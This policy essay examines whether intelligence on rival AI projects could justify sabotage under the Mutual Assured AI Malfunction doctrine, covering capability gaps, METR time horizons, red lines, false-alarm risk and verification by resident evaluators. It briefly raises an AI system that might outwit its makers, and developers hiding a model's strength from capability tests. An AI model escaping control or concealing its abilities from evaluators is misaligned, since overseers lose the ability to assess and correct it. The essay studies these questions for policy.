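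CAISI has repeatedly found the best Chinese models behind the best American ones. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American models (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In April 2026 it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Evaluators can also test for particular dangers, as when American and British government evaluators tested whether Kimi K3 could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

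Other estimates vary. The think tank report translated by 虎嗅网 put China 3 to 12 months behind and catching up quickly. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described major Chinese advances that were putting pressure on American companies. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

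A gap of 3 percent and a lag of eight months can both be accurate. If one model answers 97 percent of questions correctly and another 94 percent, the second makes twice as many mistakes, and its developer might need months to catch up. Lags measured in months are easier to interpret, but 3 to 12 months is a wide range when models improve quickly. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month lag means a 1.8-fold difference in task length, and a twelve-month lag means a tenfold difference.

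A released model also gives a poor idea of what its developer could do alone. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A developer that depends on distillation may follow closely behind the leader for years without being able to overtake it, but an observer looking only at test scores could think it was about to. The committee is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese companies, but its finding would make the threat of Chinese dominance smaller.

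Tests also cover only the models that developers have chosen to release. Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models in November that were ahead of their public ones, and there is no reason to assume that Chinese developers are different. CAISI's eight-month estimate therefore covers only the lag between public models. The true lag is longer if American developers hold back their best models for longer than Chinese developers do, and shorter if the reverse is true.

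### Staff, secrets and plans

Hiring, job moves and scientific papers can show which problems a developer is working on, but they reveal much less about whether the work is succeeding. An agency might try to recruit someone inside the company, but even an honest employee may not know how much AI is speeding up the research. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and concluded that the company had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of models, but METR thought the results were weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. An estimate from a single informant would have the same problems.

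Public information is not enough to judge how close a rival AI project is to dangerous capability. In a June 2026 text reposted by 53AI, Anthropic noted that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires direct evidence from inside the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR obtained some of this evidence by examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. All four companies cooperated with METR, but a hostile government could not expect the same cooperation.

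A government could try to steal information about a rival's AI project. AI Frontiers argues that American companies have been easier to spy on than Chinese ones. Security at American labs was "shockingly lax" in 2025, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can watch its own citizens with few restrictions. A successful theft would provide some of the best evidence available, such as internal test results and plans for the next training run.

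Theft also changes what the thief is trying to measure, because if Chinese spies learn a new training method while checking on an American company, China's own models will improve. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer under a limit may accumulate methods it has discovered but not used, and that these can leak or be stolen too. A count of a rival's existing models would miss these unused methods, although the rival could later use them to make very fast progress.

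A developer's plans are the hardest to estimate. Public statements do not help much, because all the major American developers have said they are aiming for human-level AI or superintelligence, and Chinese ones talk of national leadership by 2030. More specific plans can change within weeks. In late November 2026, 机器之心 reports, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. An observer watching its data centres probably could not confirm this, since the company could use the same chips for experiments and customers.

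### DeepSeek and the four difficulties

Much of this evidence appeared after AI Frontiers published its August 2025 essay on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. Such threats work only if each side can tell what the other is doing, and the essay describes four reasons this is difficult.

Chips, data centres and computing power may not predict a rival AI project's progress. New algorithms, new model designs and better ways of learning from data may matter as much, and they are harder to see. Progress may also come in bursts, so that a company makes a breakthrough and uses it before its rivals understand what has happened. The work also goes on in many places. By the essay's count, at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some of them across several sites. Governments would need spies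 to follow all this, and the target could not easily tell whether a spy had come to check its progress or to steal its methods. It might respond with more secrecy, false information or retaliation.

The essay's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American developers used for their best models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. The release shocked financial markets. The essay quotes The Cipher Brief, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many American developers professed surprise. The Cipher Brief inferred that US intelligence agencies had given no warning of DeepSeek's achievement.

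The surprise over DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence that people were watching the wrong things, but weaker evidence that nobody could have known it was coming. DeepSeek had released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and the base model for R1 in December. Testing those models would have given an analyst some weeks' warning, while counting chips would have given a reason for complacency. R1 was also an attempt to catch up, which is easier to spot because other developers have already shown what is possible. A company that discovered something new and kept it secret would give much less warning.

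Anthropic's figures strongly support the essay's point about chips and computing power. The evidence on sudden bursts is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, but faster progress is not an overnight leap. Having many companies to watch also has an advantage the essay does not consider, because more people know the secrets and can leak them. The worry about espionage has a precedent in the reported eavesdropping during UN inspections of Iraq.

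### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

Even if an agency overcomes all these problems and judges a rival's best model correctly, its assessment still has to reach a leader, who may take months to decide how to respond.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest estimates of "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If the rival keeps up with that trend, an assessment that is *t* months old is too low by a factor of

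2^(*t*/3.6)

For a model that could do eight-hour tasks when the agency assessed it, the results are:

| Age of assessment | Error factor | Actual time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 14 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 25 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 81 hours |

On the current trend, AI models go from doing a day's work to doing two weeks' work in a year. A National Intelligence Estimate takes months to produce, so one about a rival's AI could be too low by a factor of two or three on the day the agencies approve it. American agencies took more than three years to notice that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. If the trend lasted three years, the length of the tasks models can complete would double ten times, an increase of about a thousandfold.

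An agency can allow for this by projecting the assessment forward, but it has to know how fast the rival is improving. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. An analyst using that rate would have projected a time horizon of 26 hours after a year, but the correct figure was 81 hours. The article also predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, and by November 2026 METR had found no slowdown.

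A time horizon ten times longer doesn't make a model ten times more dangerous. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to study next is a large part of research, so progress on the most easily measured tasks may be a poor guide to when AI could take over research.

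Measuring the strongest models is difficult even for testers who can use them. Earlier in 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure, and it has since added harder tasks. An intelligence agency would also have to keep making its tests harder, and it may not be able to use the models it needs to assess.

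Fast progress does make mistakes about a model's present ability matter less for predicting when it will reach a given level. Suppose an analyst overestimates a rival's time horizon by a factor of four. That is two doublings, so the predicted date will be about seven months too early. If time horizons doubled every seven months, the same mistake would make the date 14 months too early.

Mistakes about the pace are more serious. If the danger point is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, a project whose model can do eight-hour tasks is eight doublings away. It would reach that point in 29 months if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in 56 months if it doubles every seven. The 2,000-hour figure is arbitrary, though. Nobody knows where the danger point is, so an analyst could easily be wrong by several doublings in either direction.

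### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have much better evidence about AI than they had about Iraq's weapons in 2002. They can download many of the leading Chinese models and test them as often as they like, while the analysts who worried about Iraq's mobile laboratories never saw one. American developers publish test results and long safety reports, and some let outside evaluators work inside the company. Within a two-week period, OpenAI and Anthropic both revealed pretraining figures that they had previously guarded closely.

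Large training sites are hard to hide because a developer planning to use hundreds of thousands of chips needs buildings, power and suppliers, which others will usually notice before the site opens. This evidence is most useful for ruling suspects out. A country with only a few hundred advanced chips, and no access to rented ones, is not about to train a frontier model. As algorithms improve, any particular capability will require fewer chips, so this test will get weaker unless the threshold for a large site is lowered to match.

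From this evidence, an observer can say with fair confidence which developers are in the lead and, judging by public models, roughly how many months behind the others are. The CAISI evaluation and the think tank report agree reasonably well on this. Estimating how close the leader is to a dangerous capability is much harder, because even its own researchers are unsure. A government considering an attack would need to know how close the leader is, because a lead of a few months is dangerous only if the next few months of progress produce a dangerous capability.

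The best evidence also depends on developers choosing to publish it. Moonshot and DeepSeek release their models because they want people to use them, and Anthropic and OpenAI shared their figures in the hope of agreeing on limits. If a developer thought a strong result might lead another country to attack its data centres, it would have good reason to keep later results secret, as Iraq hid its enrichment work after Israel bombed Osirak.

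## What evidence could justify force against an AI project?

Some strategists want AI developers to fear an attack. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival gain lasting dominance by building a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. If each side expected sabotage, both would hold back. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

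Sabotage could begin with hackers quietly spoiling a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Most of this would be preventive force, because the target would be training a model and not about to attack anyone. Supporters of MAIM often call it preemption instead.

Before acting, a state would have to believe that:

1. the rival is close to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research without human help;
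2. the recursion will give the rival a lead that nobody can reverse, or produce a system that nobody controls;
3. the rival will use its lead to dominate others;
4. sabotage will stop the project, or delay it for long enough to matter.

The third belief is unnecessary if the danger is a system that nobody controls.

### The case for acting without proof

Supporters of preventive force have a good reason for not demanding proof. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month. If a report took three months to reach a president, it would be out of date by two and a half years' worth of ordinary research at the slower speed, or 30 years' worth at the faster one. A rival that far ahead could probably protect its data centres, so an attacker that waited for proof might lose its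 chance to act.

This argument holds only if the recursion happens at the right speed. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that if progress is too fast, the other side will not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. That would leave time to respond, but also some time to investigate.

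Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that states could regard a bid for dominance as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. But the attacker would first have to show that the rival was making such a bid. A company training a better model to sell might buy the same chips and hire the same people as a project seeking dominance.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is a discouraging precedent. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, and after the attacks inspectors lost track of its enriched uranium.

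### Red lines

A deterrent threat needs a red line, an act that will trigger the threatened response. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that represents its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, sets three conditions for a red line. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the side making the threat must be able to monitor whether the rival crosses it, and both must understand where it is.

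Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The MIRI essay objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, because a developer could quickly switch the same AIs from ordinary programming to research. The developer could also approach the line in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. METR's uncertainty about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold in 2026 supports this objection.

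Drawing the line earlier has other problems. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding security flaws, and new tools and techniques can improve a model after its training ends. Even a foreign spy who learned everything the developer knew would therefore be unable to predict what the model could eventually do.

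Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be. Laws work well with vague words such as "reasonable". Governments could clarify their limits through talks, and could use small acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

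A vague threat can deter, but it gives the government that made it little help in deciding when to carry it out. Everybody would notice if a cyberattack shut down the power grid, and a court hears both sides before it decides what was reasonable. A government that bombed a data centre, by contrast, would be relying on its own reading of secret evidence.

MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. The MIRI essay calls this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with espionage and add verification later. This could work if the early espionage is good enough, but mistakes are most likely before inspections begin.

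They also say that a rival that protected its data centres, refused to be transparent and ignored warnings would give "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But protection is weak evidence once a state has threatened sabotage. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is seeking dominance, and that it would fortify its data centres 90 percent of the time if it were, and 70 percent of the time if it only wanted to protect its business. Seeing the fortifications would raise the chance that it is seeking dominance only to 24 percent. Several researchers at RAND, an American think tank, recommend such protection to prevent war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter attacks by making AI development more resilient.

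The MIRI essay favours a much earlier red line, based on the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the limit would sacrifice some of the benefits of advanced AI. If states had agreed to such a limit, an accuser would have to prove only that a rival had broken it. As with Iraq's ceasefire terms, though, a breach would not prove that the rival was dangerous.

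### How much time would sabotage buy?

According to the MIRI essay, sabotage would probably only slow a rival down. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress.

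Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easier to damage than this suggests. The largest data centres give off too much heat to be built underground easily, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

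A rough calculation shows how much a partial success might achieve. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a developer left with a share *s* of its chips recovers its old effective computing power after

12 × ln(1/*s*) / ln 6 months

An attack that destroyed 11 percent of the chips would delay the rival by about three weeks. Destroying half would delay it by four to five months, and destroying 90 percent by about 15 months. The delay would be longer if the rival needed the lost chips to find better algorithms, and shorter if it could replace the chips.

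Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays a project by at least six months. A six-month delay might be valuable if the attacker used the time to negotiate, or to solve a safety problem that both sides faced. It would do less for a country trying to catch up. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, was about eight months behind the frontier, so a six-month delay would not have closed the gap.

Supporters answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the threat makes risky methods less attractive and forces the rival to spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence of making the threat, but an attacker has to justify the harm of an actual strike by the delay it expects the strike to cause.

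### Pressure to strike early

In 2025 Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned that MAIM could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". With no obvious threshold for an attack, each side would study the other's projects with near-paranoid intensity. Knowing that a rival that reached superintelligence first could block any later attack, each would also be tempted to strike before it was sure.

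Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information could cause an early or mistaken attack, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that talks, inspections and graduated smaller responses would make the race less dangerous. They are right that frightened governments could attack without any doctrine. But a doctrine that makes sabotage seem normal may make it easier to order, and the inspections that would reduce mistakes may never happen.

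In Debs and Monteiro's model, poor detection leads to attacks on states that are not arming, which suggests that better information would help more than clearer threats. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity about rivals' abilities, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, however, thinks speed itself encourages developers to neglect safety. Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders' beliefs matter more than the technology's real abilities, so a leader may attack to prevent something that was never possible.

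Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM would restrain the United States. He combines a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. His doubts include China's fear of escalation and its hope of copying American advances quickly enough to avoid falling far behind. The estimate is a forecast of what governments will do, so it doesn't establish whether an attack would be justified.

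### The threshold against a nuclear-armed rival

In the expected-cost rule, force is worthwhile only when the probability of a threat exceeds *C*/(*eH*). Suppose that a strike on Chinese or American data centres had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and that the war would do 10,000 units of harm. That alone makes the cost of force, *C*, 500. If the rival's AI would do 1,000 units of harm, and the strike had a 30 percent chance of preventing it, the threshold would be

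500 / (0.3 × 1,000) = 1.67

Even if the threat were certain, the attacker would lose 500 to avoid an expected harm of 300, so no evidence that the threat was real could justify the strike. A threat to make such a strike is also hard to believe, because a rival can do the same calculation and see that the strike would be a mistake.

Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

| Case | Harm (*H*) | Cost (*C*) | Chance force works (*e*) | Threshold |
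|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike to prevent a large but limited lead | 1,000 | 500 | 0.3 | Over 100% |
| Strike to prevent domination as bad as nuclear war | 10,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 17% |
| The same, with a 20 percent chance of nuclear war | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Strike to prevent a catastrophe ten times worse | 100,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 1.7% |
| Covert cyberattack to prevent a limited lead | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 10% |

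Most of the debate about MAIM concerns *H*. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence and destroy its rivals. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would need a plan that worked almost perfectly the first time, without a realistic test. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep vital systems off computer networks. Fearon concludes that AI might make a country much richer and better armed without enabling it to conquer even North Korea.

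Others give different reasons for a lower *H*. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that a lead may not be decisive, because rivals can steal models and strengthen their nuclear forces. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and expects scientific discoveries and new weapons to take years to become useful. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that a country would still have to turn its AI into wealth and military power, and might not always succeed.

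If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons weaken the case for force because the attacker's arsenal protects it from domination, which lowers *H*, and the target's arsenal raises *C*. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, that protection may soon disappear, so the attacker has to act while the target can still retaliate. The critics also dispute *e*, because they doubt sabotage would gain much time, and *C*, because they think sabotage would probably escalate.

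Spying cannot resolve most of this uncertainty, because, as Delaney notes, even a government that understood a rival's project accurately might fail to predict how the technology would affect the balance of power. An informant could report that AI had taken over a company's research, but perhaps nobody at the company would know whether the resulting technology could disarm a nuclear power.

More specific evidence could settle part of the argument about *H*. An article from the Modern War Institute describes how advanced AI might find missile submarines from their wakes or from tiny changes in water temperature, though AI might also help submarines to hide. Proof that a rival's model had found a reliable way to track submarines would indicate a threat to nuclear deterrence much more strongly than a high test score, but it might arrive very late. A government would still have to show that destroying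 data centres would remove the danger, since the rival could have copied the method elsewhere.

The low threshold for covert cyberattacks is also a problem. Mueller points out that when an attack takes few resources, there is little reason not to try it, even if it will probably fail. Governments are therefore most likely to act on poor evidence when they use the mildest kinds of force. They may also underestimate the harm, because the same computers can serve civilian businesses and the armed forces, and a rival may mistake limited sabotage for the start of a wider attack.

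### Sixty chances to be wrong

MAIM would require governments to keep making these judgments for years. Suppose that an agency has a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly concluding that a rival has crossed a red line. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70 percent

If two countries watch each other with the same error rate, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one raises a false alarm. To keep one country's five-year risk below 10 percent, its agency would need a monthly error rate below 0.18 percent, or about one mistake in 570 months.

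In practice, results from different months are not fully independent. Analysts may hold a mistaken theory for years, as the CIA did about Iraq's aluminium tubes. This dependence lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, to 2 percent in the extreme case where every month has the same result. But in that case, a false alarm would last the full five years.

Real threats may also be much rarer than false alarms. If there is a 20 percent chance of a real bid for dominance during the five years, and an 80 percent chance that the agency would detect it, the agency can expect 0.16 true alarms and about 1.2 false ones, so only about 12 percent of alarms would be real.

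If the government responded only to alarms in two consecutive months, and the errors were independent, its five-year risk of acting by mistake would fall from 70 percent to about 2 percent. But waiting would delay the response by a month, which would allow ten months' worth of ordinary research if AI is doing a decade's work in a year. The second alarm would also have to come from new evidence. If both months' reports relied on the same informant, waiting would help very little.

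Responding in steps reduces the harm from each false alarm, since a government might begin with a diplomatic warning or a minor cyberattack. This is one of the best arguments for MAIM's version of deterrence over a policy of immediate strikes. But a rival that suffers sabotage after every false alarm will probably hide more of its work, which would make the next estimate less accurate.

### How AI differs from the nuclear cases

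| | Nuclear programmes | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Iran held uranium enriched to 60 percent for about four years before the 2025 attacks | The length of task that models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months |
| Physical signature | Reactors, enrichment plants and traces of uranium | Data centres that look much the same whatever their chips are doing |
| Inspectors | The IAEA has legal rights of access, though states sometimes refuse it | Evaluators mostly depend on a developer's permission |
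| Civilian use | Power plants need much less enrichment than weapons | One model can serve businesses, scientists and armies |
| Intent | Leaders decide whether to build a bomb | Dangerous abilities may appear without anyone having chosen them |

Nuclear tests leave physical evidence that rivals can collect from far away. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to catch radioactive particles from the first Soviet test. According to the Modern War Institute's article, some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb until they saw more evidence. An AI system would leave nothing similar in the air when it became superintelligent. CNAS warns that the arrival of human-level AI might be neither a single event nor observable.

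Inspectors would also find it harder to separate civilian from military uses. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspections thorough enough to tell the two apart would expose military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that would make military AI recognisable. This could help with ordinary weapons but would help less with automated AI research, which a civilian company could do on unmarked machines.

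The biggest difference from the Iranian case is that it may be unclear whose intentions matter. When Khamenei's intentions were in doubt, everyone still knew that the decision was his. In the United States, private companies build the leading models, and the government might buy them, take control of them or have little to do with them. Outsiders may not distinguish between these arrangements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

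Patell and Guest add that a government's intentions may change once it has much more power. A country that behaves well while others can punish it may behave differently when they can't, and new leaders may take office in the meantime. Evidence of what a rival wants today is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with a superintelligence.

The intentions of the developer and its government matter much less if the danger is a system that neither can control. The Modern War Institute's article notes that nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit its makers. A developer could sincerely promise never to harm another country and still be wrong about what its next model would do. An attacker worried about this would need evidence about the developer's competence at safety, and even the developer may not have good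 evidence about that.

### What a developer could prove

A developer knows far more about its own project than a foreign government does, so there is good reason to ask it to supply some of the evidence. But AI developers have not accepted anything like Iraq's duty to account for its weapons, and they have legitimate secrets, so a refusal to open their records is weak evidence against them. Developers could more easily meet a limited burden of proof if both sides knew beforehand what they had to show.

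The simplest evidence would be an inventory of a rival country's chips. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest technology that verifies where chips are. A foreign government could use it to learn how much computing power the rival had and whether many chips had disappeared, but not what the chips were doing or how good the rival's algorithms were. Even small gaps in tracking would matter. If a country had 3 million H100 chips and the system tracked 99 percent of them, the missing 30,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days.

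Inspectors in a data centre could check its records and perhaps establish whether it was training a model, serving customers or running automated research. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using AI to help with inspections, which might let inspectors check a claim without seeing all the code. But inspectors could not rule out work at a site they didn't know about. A developer would also worry that inspectors might steal its methods or help choose targets for an attack. Iran says IAEA inspections could do the same.

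Agreed capability tests would give a foreign government more direct evidence. They might show that a model could carry out a long research project alone or break into well-protected computers. A poor result would be less informative, because a developer that feared an attack would want its model to seem weak. It could submit an older model or leave out the tools that made the new one dangerous. Inspectors would need to confirm that they were testing the strongest model in use and repeat the tests whenever the developer improved it.

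Resident evaluators could do some of this checking. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

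A foreign government could learn from the evaluators' reports whether a company had much stronger models than it had released, and roughly how much of its research was done by AI. It could not see the redacted evidence, or learn about secret government projects that the evaluators could not examine. The evaluators also have no duty to report to Beijing. Chinese officials might suspect that Washington would stop the evaluators from publishing any alarming findings.

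That suspicion can remove much of the value of a reassuring report. Suppose China believes there is a 20 percent chance that an American project has crossed a red line, and that evaluators would clear 95 percent of harmless projects. If it thinks they would also clear 30 percent of dangerous ones, a clean report lowers the probability to 7 percent. If it thinks that censorship and error would lead them to clear 70 percent of dangerous ones, the probability falls only to 16 percent. Under the 10 percent threshold for a covert cyberattack, China would hold back in the first case but go ahead in the second. Evaluators from several countries, or from an international body that could protect secrets, would probably be more convincing than evaluators chosen by the company.

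None of these measures would prove what a government would do with its lead. Patell and Guest argue that the United States could still reduce the risk of an attack without fully reassuring its rivals, because they are uncertain about several things. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI could give any country decisive power, a 60 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 60 percent chance that it would then use that power to threaten the rival's survival. Multiplied together, these give 18 percent, just above the 17 percent threshold in the table. If American commitments lowered the last figure to 40 percent, the total would fall to 12 percent, and an attack would no longer be worthwhile.

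Promises alone would probably not reassure a rival, since an aggressive government could make the same promises and break them later. One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions governing a model's behavior. Delaney suggests that the model could refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. A rival could test a copy to see whether it obeyed, but would also need proof that the American armed forces were using the same model.
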